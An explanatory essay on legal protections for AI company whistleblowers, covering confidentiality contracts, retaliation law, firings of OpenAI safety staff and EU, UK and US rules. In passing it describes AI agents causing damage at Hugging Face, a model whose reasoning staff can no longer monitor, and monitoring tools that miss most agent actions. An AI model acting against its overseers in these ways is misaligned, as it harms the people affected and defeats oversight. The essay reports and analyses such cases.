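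The exit contract that Vox obtained gives each side some support. It allowed reports to government agencies, as OpenAI said, but required former employees to waive any reward for them. The SEC later penalised Foot Locker for the same combination. If it had treated OpenAI the same way, the waiver alone could have been a violation.

There is no public record of a ruling on the complaint. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not determine whether it had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study that follows events into 2026, says nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took direct action. The SEC may have investigated privately and dropped the matter.

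The complaint brought political pressure. Five senators wrote to Sam Altman in July. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many requests employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed each one. The answer would help show whether staff knew they didn't need permission, since those who knew would have had little reason to ask.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October. The company told staff they could give documents to the SEC or any other agency "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations". Even this wording did not clearly cover a body like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models but enforces no laws.

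### The right to discuss working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act protects some conversations that a broad confidentiality agreement seems to forbid. Most private-sector employees may discuss pay and working conditions with one another, and may take a shared complaint to a government agency or the press. The Act does not cover supervisors or independent contractors. OpenAI acknowledges in its policy that staff may go to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act.

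This right helps a safety team when its working conditions are part of the danger. Engineers could complain together that six people are doing the work of 20, or that they are working through the night to finish a month of testing in a week, and outsiders could draw conclusions about the tests. But the right would not normally extend to the test results, because the harm a product might do to its users is not a working condition of the people who build it.

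### A memo on a failed safety test

Suppose a safety engineer at a large AI company in California receives an internal memo about a new model. In a test, the model gave useful help with attacks on computer networks in 38 of 200 attempts, or 19%. The company's published safety framework sets a limit of 5%. According to the memo, a vice-president saw the result and approved the launch anyway. Two more pages describe the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) and explain why it let the requests through.

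Bullock and Arnold imagine a similar company, which releases a model with weak safeguards after a test shows that it can carry out devastating cyberattacks. They consider it highly uncertain whether that company has broken the law. The engineer is better off because her company published a limit. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so she can report a suspected violation as well as a danger.

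| Item in the memo | Kind of information | Who could lawfully receive it | Does the warning need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure rate** | Confidential | A manager with authority over her, her lawyer, the California attorney general | Yes |
| **Vice-president's decision** | Confidential | The same people | Yes |
| **Architecture** | Trade secret | Colleagues cleared to see it; her lawyer or the attorney general, in confidence and solely to report the suspected violation | No |

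The company might claim that the failure rate is a trade secret too. The law defines trade secrets more broadly than Saunders does, and a failed experiment can have commercial value if knowing about it would save competitors from repeating it. Competitors would learn very little from the figure of 38 in 200 alone but might learn a lot if they also saw the design that produced it, which is a good reason to separate the two.

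She could report the problem to the attorney general like this:

> In a pre-release test, the model gave useful help with attacks on computer networks in 38 of 200 attempts (19%). The company's published safety framework sets a limit of 5%. A vice-president saw this result on 3 March and approved the launch for 9 March without a further test. Investigators can confirm the figures in the company's test records. The cause lies in the model's design, which the company can explain to them in confidence.

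The report contains what an investigator needs to start work: a result, a rule, a decision, a deadline and a place to look for proof. Attaching the whole memo would be a mistake because it would also reveal the architecture. If she wants to supply the memo, she can remove the two pages about the design and say that she removed them.

If the company had published no limit, SB 53 would protect her report only if she had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. To safely share the architecture, even with the attorney general, she would also need to suspect some other violation, perhaps of the unfair competition law that California has invoked against OpenAI. She could avoid that problem by leaving the architecture out of her report.

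None of these laws clearly protects her if she sends the same report to a journalist. Saunders's version of the third principle would protect her, because the report contains no trade secrets. But if there were an adequate process for reporting anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, under the fourth principle she should use it first.

She could still say in public that the company ought to release the results of its network-attack tests before it launches the model. This statement uses only public facts and her own opinion. But people who know where she works may guess that the results are bad, and her employer may treat the statement as a leak. Saunders protects opinions that "don't reveal confidential information", and it is unclear whether a strong hint reveals any.

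### When the secret is the danger

Sometimes an employee's safety concern is about a design that is itself a trade secret. Suppose a company builds a model that reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, so staff can no longer read its reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The method worries an engineer there, but it may also be the company's most valuable secret.

An employee can convey much of a concern by describing the effect and leaving out the method. For example, she could report that staff can no longer read the model's reasoning, which explains the problem to a regulator without revealing to competitors how to build the system. She can probably describe most dangers this way, since what matters to the public is what a system does.

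But the company might reply that a new monitoring tool makes up for the loss. An expert would need to know how the model and the tool work to judge that reply. The expert could learn this in confidence, and publishing the details would add little to the expert's judgement while revealing the design to everyone. Companies therefore have a strong argument against employees taking such details straight to the press, but a weak one against employees giving them to an independent recipient bound to secrecy.

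US law makes the confidential route risky if the company has broken no law. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity in section 1833(b) to reports of a "substantial and specific danger" while keeping its short list of recipients. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act might do something similar. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* interprets the bill as letting staff share potential trade secrets with oversight bodies, but not with the public. Amending trade secret law itself would leave less room for dispute.

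Once a company has released a model, an employee may not need to reveal the company's secrets to expose a problem. Written Description (2025), a law blog, says a company has arguably failed to protect information that users can extract from its model with simple prompts. An employee who knows that a public chatbot behaves dangerously could suggest that outside researchers test that behaviour and find the evidence themselves. She should still avoid publishing prompts that would help an attacker. This approach doesn't work for a model that only the company can use.

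### When the company calls everything secret

Companies write their confidentiality clauses broadly, as OpenAI did in its 2024 exit contract. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* covers anything a contractor should reasonably understand to be confidential, except information that is already public or that the contractor obtains legitimately from someone else. The vice-president's decision in the memo would almost certainly count as confidential under either contract.

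A company cannot make information a trade secret just by calling it one. The National Law Review's *The AI Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a company suing over a trade secret must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also be valuable because it is secret, and sparing the company embarrassment does not count as such value. But a company can sue for breach of contract over information that is not a trade secret, so a broad definition in the contract may still frighten an employee who would win under trade secret law.

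Secrecy claims can also keep information from people who urgently need it. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal complains that courts have often refused to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that produced evidence against them. She sees whistleblower protection as a way to offset this secrecy. Christopher Wylie, one of her examples, risked liability under his non-disclosure agreements to reveal that Cambridge Analytica had harvested around 50 million Facebook profiles for political advertising, and federal inquiries followed.

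Companies can fairly object that employees sometimes misjudge what is harmless. A failure rate, a launch date and the cost of a test might each seem trivial, but a competitor could combine them to work out how far along a product is. This is a reason to let an independent recipient see the facts before the public does. It doesn't justify a confidentiality clause that covers everything, because an honest employee couldn't use such a clause to distinguish a design secret from an embarrassing fact.

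A company could help employees understand what they may reveal by publishing a short list of what it regards as trade secrets, such as source code, model architecture and training methods, and a second list of information too dangerous to publish. It could then state that no confidentiality agreement prevents staff from reporting anything else to a regulator or an independent recipient. According to AIWI, the Future of Life Institute gave only Anthropic full marks for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored seven out of ten, and Meta and xAI scored zero.

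Clear lists would also help companies, which could cite a specific rule when they accused someone of breaking it. OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Constantin reports that the researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

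## Whether promises of non-retaliation hold

OpenAI promises not to punish employees who raise safety concerns in good faith. It says it kept that promise because it fired the three safety researchers for something else. The researchers believe they lost their jobs for putting safety first.

Advocates of legislation doubt that promises of non-retaliation mean much when the company that makes them also decides whether it has kept them. To judge whether such a promise will hold, an employee needs to know, beyond what the policy says, what the company could do to her and whether she could prove its reason for doing it.

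### What a company can do to an employee

Dismissal is the most visible penalty, and at an AI company it can cost far more than a salary. Suppose an engineer's contract gives her $4 million in shares over four years, in equal monthly amounts. If the company fires her after 18 months, she loses the $2.5 million in shares she hasn't yet received. The company doesn't have to claw anything back, as OpenAI threatened to do in 2024. If it also excludes her from its share sales, she may have no way to sell the $1.5 million in shares she has already earned.

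A manager can seriously harm a whistleblower's career without firing her. Safety researchers need unreleased models, computing power and internal documents. An employee who loses access to them keeps her title and pay but can't do her job, and a year later her poor results give the company a seemingly legitimate reason to dismiss her. California courts ask whether an action materially affected the terms of someone's employment, so losing a major project might count as retaliation, while being left out of a few meetings might not.

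Some staff could also lose the right to live in the country. An employee on an H-1B visa, a common US visa for skilled workers, normally has at most 60 days after a dismissal to find a new sponsor, switch to another immigration status or leave. Her family's right to stay usually depends on hers. She may consider this before filing a report, even if her manager never mentions it.

Retaliation can make it harder for a whistleblower to find her next job. Few companies build the most advanced models, and their safety staff tend to know one another. A former manager can hint over the phone that she is careless with secrets, which leaves no record and is almost impossible to disprove.

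### How often reporters suffer, and how often they win

Figures on retaliation come from other industries and vary widely. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of corporate fraud, 82% of the named employees who exposed a fraud said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly as a result. Beri and Baker put the rate of retaliation against famous whistleblowers at 57% to 67%. Both samples consist of people whose reports became public, and those reports probably embarrassed employers more than most do.

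Surveys of ordinary employees avoid that problem, but they measure what people believe happened to them, since respondents judge for themselves why a boss turned cold or a promotion went to somebody else. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US research group, asked American employees who had reported misconduct whether they had suffered retaliation. In 2017, 44% said yes, and in 2020, 79% did. The actual rate of retaliation is unlikely to have almost doubled in three years.

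Few whistleblowers who take legal action over retaliation win a ruling. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined the first three years of cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, the corporate fraud law. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that Department of Labor investigators decided, and 6.5% of those that went on to the department's judges. Some others settled and may have received money.

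Many of the employees Moberly counted lost because they missed a deadline or because the department decided the law didn't cover their employer, so the low figures don't mean that more than nine in ten complaints were false. Moberly also thought officials had often demanded more proof than the law required. The figures are nearly 20 years old, but they are a warning to AI staff because S. 1792, the AI whistleblower bill before the Senate, would send complaints to the same department.

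### When the employer gives another reason

A company that fires someone for complaining usually records another reason, such as a reorganisation, a bad review or a broken rule. Most people who have worked somewhere for a few years have broken some rule, perhaps by forwarding a document to a personal account or discussing a project over dinner. If a company looks for a violation by an employee it wants to remove, it will probably find a real one, even if it would have ignored the same violation by anyone else.

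Outsiders can also see retaliation where there is none, because raising concerns is part of safety staff's job. If nine in ten members of a safety team criticised a launch in the past year, then about nine in ten dismissals from that team would follow such criticism even if the company chose whom to dismiss at random. A dismissal after an objection is therefore weaker evidence of retaliation when the employee is a safety researcher than when she is an accountant who has complained once in ten years.

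Employment law has several ways of handling these disputes. In a federal lawsuit over retaliation for a discrimination complaint, the employee must prove that the company would not have punished her without the complaint. That is a hard thing to prove about somebody else's decision. Many whistleblower laws use the easier "contributing factor" test instead, which has two steps:

1. The employee shows that her report probably played some part in the decision. It doesn't have to be the main reason.
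2. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report.

Suppose an engineer reports a dangerous test and gets a poor review the same month. Her manager writes to a colleague that she has "become difficult since she went to Compliance", and the company fires her. The message is probably enough to show that her report contributed to the firing. The company could still win if it showed that it had fired everyone else with the same review score, including people who had never complained.

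The US Supreme Court clarified the first step in Murray v. UBS Securities (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research for the bank UBS about securities backed by commercial mortgages, and financial rules required him to certify that his reports expressed his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports. UBS fired him in February 2012 and said it was cutting costs. A jury awarded Murray about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge hadn't told jurors that they must find "retaliatory intent".

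The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A whistleblower has to show that the report contributed to the decision, but doesn't have to prove that the employer felt any ill will. It would still be retaliation if a manager who liked an employee fired her only because her reports had upset her colleagues.

Murray still had no final judgment thirteen years after his dismissal. After the ruling, the appeals court ordered a new trial in February 2025, this time objecting to an instruction that let jurors find for him if his report "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him.

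Murray's case concerned Sarbanes-Oxley, but S. 1792 would apply the same two steps to claims by AI staff. California already applies them to claims under SB 53, its AI safety law, and section 1102.5, its general whistleblower law. In Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes (2022), the state's Supreme Court held that an employee suing under section 1102.5 doesn't have to prove that her employer's stated reason was false. A company with a genuine reason to fire her can still lose if it can't show that it would have fired her for that reason even if she hadn't blown the whistle.

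The test only helps someone whose report the law protects. In the best-known disputes at AI companies, meeting that condition may be harder than proving the company's motives.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on safety work, over alleged leaks. Silicon UK, a technology news site, reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites The Information as reporting that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman five months earlier. OpenAI might therefore have wanted Aschenbrenner gone for reasons unrelated to secrets or safety.

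Aschenbrenner disputed the leak, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which recalls his case. In June 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the document was about the safety measures future systems would need and that he had checked it for sensitive material before sending it. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

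He also told Patel that he had earlier sent board members his memo criticising OpenAI's security, and that the company later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than giving him a warning. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Mowshowitz, who retold the story at the time, noted that the details were "at least according to Leopold".

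If OpenAI did tell him that, he could easily meet the first step of the contributing-factor test. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him over the document alone, which would be hard after telling him that the document alone deserved a warning. He might still have lost, because California's SB 53 did not exist yet and section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking, while weak security may not be illegal. S. 1792 would have suited his case much better because it covers security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model.

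### The executive who opposed "adult mode", January 2026

OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to radio station KFGO's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed an employee within weeks of her objections, which included concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern, but concede that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation.

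The public evidence doesn't favour either side much. A colleague may have had a genuine grievance. OpenAI may also have pursued a minor grievance harder than usual because the executive opposed a product launch, and under the contributing-factor test that could be enough to count as retaliation. It would help to know whether the colleague complained before or after she opposed the launch, who investigated, and how OpenAI handled similar complaints against people who had raised no objections. OpenAI has a decent reason not to publish this, since it owes the colleague some privacy, but an outside investigator could review the records without exposing anyone.

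Her warnings might not have qualified for protection either. SB 53 had just come into force, but a chatbot that writes erotica is unlikely to pose the kind of catastrophic risk it covers. She would probably have had to argue under section 1102.5 that the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children online.

### Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied "monitorability", meaning how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and catch it planning something it shouldn't. Both helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine the breach. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that nobody could monitor. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.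 She had also coined the term "pacing", which others used in *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

The fired OpenAI safety team members' trouble seems to have begun on 1 September, when The Information reported on the design behind Astra, a new OpenAI model (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The design was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak and started looking for the source.

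The account of what happened next comes mainly from the Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Free Press Journal. In September, OpenAI's security team called the researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who Constantin says was then at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. The team found that some of the chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time.

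Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting that security-minded people often use for everything, though they would also be a sensible precaution for a leaker. The researchers' use of the setting doesn't show what their messages contained, and it may have destroyed evidence that could have cleared them.

OpenAI could probably ask for the phones legally. California generally forbids employers to demand access to workers' personal accounts and messages, but makes an exception for material that an employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. However, if other employees expect the company to ask for their phones whenever a story appears in the press, they may decide not to contact a lawyer or a whistleblower group at all, because their phones may hold the messages.

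#### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on 1 October. Korbak said that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI said that day that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI replied on X the next morning that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

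BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) gives the fullest version of OpenAI's reply. The company said it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It denied that the decision was about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was "deeply sad" about the outcome and praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas.

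OpenAI did not say what the breach was, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted at the time. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. An employer may have good reasons for saying little, since a detailed accusation could reveal the secrets it was trying to protect or lead to a defamation lawsuit. But an accusation this vague is hard to answer, and future employers can read it.

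OpenAI had some reason to worry about spies. A few weeks before the dismissals, the authorities had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company in that position might treat an ambiguous Signal chat more severely than it would have a year earlier, regardless of what it thought of the people involved.

#### The researchers' answer

The reasons the researchers say they heard are more specific, and each of them heard a different one.

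Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say the investigation had no precedent and the company was developing its rules as it went along. They say he tried to follow the rules that existed at the time.

Balesni says the company told him it had lost trust in him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies and seemed to support it. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

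Wang says her reason involved an executive's email account, which OpenAI had let her access so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

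All three deny being the source for The Information. They point out that the story undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. Their argument is plausible, though a leaker can misjudge the effect of a leak. Their letter also mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. The letter does not discuss Signal or Greenblatt, whose role became public about two weeks later.

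The researchers' claim that they never gave outsiders confidential information is harder to interpret. Korbak must have discussed non-public facts with METR, since METR was there to investigate them. The researchers presumably mean that they shared nothing without permission. Balesni's case may also depend on what counts as confidential. He removed the details he considered sensitive, but a company that treats all non-public information as confidential could object to the rest, so both sides may be describing the same documents accurately.

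#### The reaction outside the company

On 12 October, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argued in Fortune that the firings showed why AI companies should not police themselves. All three campaign on this issue and say they help AI whistleblowers speak out. Koch leads AIWI and also co-wrote the article that calls the January dismissal part of a pattern.

They emphasize the timing. On 12 September Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. On 29 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later OpenAI fired METR's main technical contact. The sequence looks bad, but the inquiry into the leak had begun weeks before anyone signed the accord. A company can also want outside auditors and still insist on deciding what its staff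 tell them.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to limit what auditors could see. The company said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would give details within weeks. If those contracts gave assessors broad access, it would be harder to believe that OpenAI had fired the three researchers to keep assessors out.

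The 20 House Democrats who wrote to Altman on 29 October called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside safety group. That goes further than the researchers do, since they deny sharing anything confidential. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, due by 13 November. The lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

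Those are the right questions, but a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer them. A court or a committee with subpoena power could demand the records.

### How the legal test would apply

If the researchers worked in California and sued under SB 53, all three could probably show that they were "covered employees", because their jobs involved assessing or managing the risks of advanced models. OpenAI knew what they worked on, and dismissal is plainly a penalty. Their main difficulty would be identifying a report that the law protects.

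Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI told them it was firing them over their contact with outside safety organisations. That account weakens their legal case, because SB 53 does not recognise METR or Redwood Research as recipients of protected disclosures. If OpenAI fired Balesni only for talking too much to outside experts, it may have acted unfairly and frightened its remaining staff without breaking the law.

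The researchers would have a stronger case if they could link their dismissals to warnings they gave internally. According to The Wall Street Journal, they campaigned inside OpenAI to keep its systems open to scrutiny. Korbak had investigated why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and Balesni had discussed the loss of monitorability with directors and executives. A warning that staff could no longer tell whether a model was trying to escape their control comes close to one of the catastrophic risks listed in SB 53. But the researchers would need evidence that they warned of such a danger, or of a breach of OpenAI's published safety framework. A general argument that the industry should prefer monitorable models would probably not be enough.

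If they found such a warning, they would have to show that it probably contributed to the decision. Under the reasoning in Murray, it wouldn't matter that OpenAI regretted losing them. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired each of them even without the warning. It would need separate proof for each of the three, because evidence about Korbak's messages wouldn't show what was in Wang's inbox.

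| Question | Answer that would help the researchers | Answer that would help OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **What had they told managers before September?** | They warned in writing of a catastrophic danger or a broken safety rule | They argued in general terms for monitorable models |
| **What did they send to Greenblatt?** | Public facts and their own opinions | Unpublished details of Astra's design |
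| **What were the rules on talking to METR?** | OpenAI had no written rule, or wrote one afterwards | A written rule was in force, and Korbak knew of it |
| **What happened with the executive's email?** | Logs confirm Wang's requests to IT and her prompt report | Logs show that she opened other messages or used what she read |
| **How did OpenAI treat other staff?** | It only warned people who had done the same things | It fired people outside the safety teams for similar conduct |

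Some of these questions are easy to answer because IT departments keep records of requests and policy documents are dated. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", while the researchers say the company was still writing the relevant ones. The dates on those policies should show who is right.

The Signal chats are harder to assess because, if the messages are gone from every phone, nobody can show exactly what they contained. That uncertainty would hurt OpenAI at the second step of the test, where the company would have the burden of proof. But Greenblatt could testify, and a judge might be less sympathetic to the researchers if they had deleted messages after learning of the investigation.

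How OpenAI treated other staff could matter most. If hundreds of employees signed the pacing petition and kept their jobs, that would support OpenAI's claim that it doesn't fire people merely for speaking up, but it would not show how the company treats people who do more than sign. A closer comparison would be with an engineer on a product team who talked about unreleased work with a friend at another company. If OpenAI had only warned that engineer, it would struggle to explain why it fired the safety researchers.

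A court could order OpenAI to produce these records, and Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI may show how that works. But many employment disputes end in private arbitration or a confidential settlement, and then the public learns nothing. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which received the researchers' letter, could instead hire an outside investigator and publish a summary without the technical details. Even a critic of the company might accept the result if the investigator had seen the policies, the logs and the surviving messages.

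OpenAI could also make its next dispute easier to judge by giving anyone it dismisses from a safety team a written reason on the day of the dismissal. Korbak says he received his reason only orally. With a written reason, the employee would know which accusation to answer, and the company would find it harder to substitute a stronger one later.

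## When public disclosure becomes acceptable

The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October deny leaking anything. The open letter's fourth principle asks companies not to punish employees who do make confidential information public because "other processes have failed". Companies have more reason to fear this request than the letter's other three principles, since information can't be made confidential again once it is published.

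### What counts as a failed process

In Saunders's example of failure, Eve waits out her company's 30-day deadline before she talks to a reporter. In his example of abuse, she skips the process and posts a rant that includes intellectual property. The second example combines two wrongs, so it doesn't settle how to judge someone who skips the process but reveals nothing valuable, or someone who follows it patiently and then publishes a design.

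An employee needs only two dates to show that a company missed the deadline for replying, but the company can meet it with a last-minute form letter. Saunders's wording gives some protection against this because the reply has to indicate how the company will address the concern, which "We have noted your report" would not do.

An inadequate reply is harder to identify, because people who lose an argument usually think the answer was inadequate. One useful test is whether the reply addresses the facts. If an engineer reports that a monitoring tool misses most of what AI agents do, the company should say whether she is right, and then what it will change or why it accepts the risk. If the reply never mentions the tool, the process has failed. If the company gives reasons that she considers reckless, a third party needs to judge, and the letter doesn't specify who. Saunders adds that companies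 should not retaliate against staff who publicly claim that the process has failed. This would protect an employee who honestly but wrongly believes it has. Without that protection, a company could punish her and then dispute for years whether its reply was adequate.

Sometimes a report goes to the person it concerns, as when an executive receives hotline reports about their own decisions. The signatories would not consider this an adequate process, so by their standard the employee could go public without using it.

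Neither the letter nor Saunders's examples cover emergencies. OpenAI's agents did much of their damage at Hugging Face in 13 hours, so a 30-day deadline is too long for that kind of danger. Going to a newspaper is also slow. An engineer who learns that a test is attacking another company would do more good by calling that company, which can disconnect its servers, than by calling a reporter, but few whistleblower laws provide for a call to the victim.

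### The law in the EU, the UK and the US

Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive covers most of these kinds of failure. It protects a person who goes public after reporting to an authority, either directly or after an internal report, if nobody took appropriate action in time. An internal report alone is not enough. The company has three months from acknowledging a report to give feedback, and the authority has three months, or six in justified cases. An employee who reports to her company first and waits out both periods could therefore wait six to nine months. Under the Directive's preamble, courts should judge by objective criteria whether the response was appropriate, looking at whether the authority checked the allegation and ended the breach.

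A whistleblower may go straight to the public if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because somebody might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company. In either situation, she is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

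The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 covers Google DeepMind's staff in London. It protects warnings about a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law forbids the danger. To go to the press, a worker must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, and she must not do it for personal gain, such as by selling her story. One of three things must also be true: she has already told her employer or the official regulator much the same thing, she reasonably expects to be punished if she tells them, or there is no official regulator for the problem and she expects her employer to hide the evidence. The Act sets no deadline for the employer or regulator to respond.

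Even then, going public must have been reasonable in all the circumstances. An employment tribunal considers whom she told, how serious the problem was, whether it was continuing, and what the employer or regulator had done or could have been expected to do about an earlier report. If the failure was "exceptionally serious", she does not have to be in one of the three situations, but her choice must still be reasonable. The Act suits AI well because a tribunal can take account of a launch date, but the worker learns whether she was protected only after she has gone public.

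European human rights law goes further, because it can protect people who disclose practices that are legal and already known to management. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist 16 documents about the lawful tax arrangements of multinational companies. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, but in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression. The European court accepted that reporting internally would have been no use, because the arrangements were part of the firm's normal business and its managers already knew about them. Many AI safety concerns are also about things executives already know, such as a company's whole approach to building powerful models.

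In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers. In Tides v. Boeing (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley, the corporate fraud law, did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

Federal employees have more freedom to go to the press. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money. His agency fired him three years later, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour. The Whistleblower Protection Act lets federal staff tell anyone, including the press, about a "substantial and specific danger", unless a statute forbids it or the information is classified. S. 1792 uses the same phrase for AI staff but doesn't let them choose whom to tell.

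### Two ethical tests

An employee also has to decide whether going public would be right, whatever the law allows. The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test in 1981, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He thought an employee was permitted to go public if three conditions held:

1. The product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
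2. She has told her immediate superior about it.
3. If that achieved nothing, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

De George thought an employee had a duty to go public only if two more conditions held. She must have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to believe that going public would bring about the needed change at an acceptable risk to herself. He concluded that Ford's engineers had no such duty.

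These conditions fit a car better than an untested AI model. De George wrote of harm that a product "will" do, and engineers could estimate how often a fuel tank would burn. Nobody can say with similar confidence that a model will escape and hurt people. If certainty were necessary, an employee could almost never warn of a catastrophe before it happened. A sensible version for AI would consider both the size of the harm and its probability, so that a 5% chance of thousands of deaths would count as serious. But the decision would then depend heavily on the employee's own estimate, and insiders' estimates vary widely.

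Michael Davis, another philosopher, criticised the test in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). He pointed out that real whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm, often speak after it has happened, and usually suffer badly for it. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, gave evidence after it had exploded, when he could no longer save the crew. Most people still think he was right to speak.

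Davis based the duty on complicity. An employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through work she does voluntarily, and if she believes that her organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. Both beliefs must be justified and true. He doesn't require her to show that publicity will succeed. His test fits AI researchers well, since they often say they are helping to build something dangerous. But it gives less guidance to an employee who discovers a danger in another team's work. It also leaves open how much she should reveal, which matters most when the information is itself dangerous.

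### One case on six calendars

Suppose an engineer maintains the software that monitors AI agents during a company's internal tests. She finds that it records only a tenth of what they do, although the company promised full monitoring in its published safety framework. The company plans a month-long test in which agents practise breaking into computer networks. It has the kind of reporting process the letter describes and promises to answer reports within 30 days.

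- **1 March:** she sends an anonymous report, which reaches the board, a regulator and an independent recipient the same day.
- **3 March:** the company and the regulator acknowledge it.
- **31 March:** the 30 days end without an answer.
- **6 April:** the company replies that it has noted her concern and that the test will go ahead.
- **20 April:** the test begins.

| Test | When could she tell a reporter? | Why |
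|---|---|---|
| **The letter, with Saunders's deadline** | From 31 March | The company missed its deadline, and its late reply doesn't address the problem |
| **EU, Article 15** | Early June, or sooner in an emergency | The regulator has at least three months to act |
| **UK Act** | No fixed date: a weak case on 2 March, a much better one after 6 April | She has told her employer, so the tribunal would ask whether going public was reasonable |
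| **California's SB 53, or S. 1792** | Never | Neither protects disclosures to journalists |
| **De George** | From 6 April | The board has had her report and done nothing effective |
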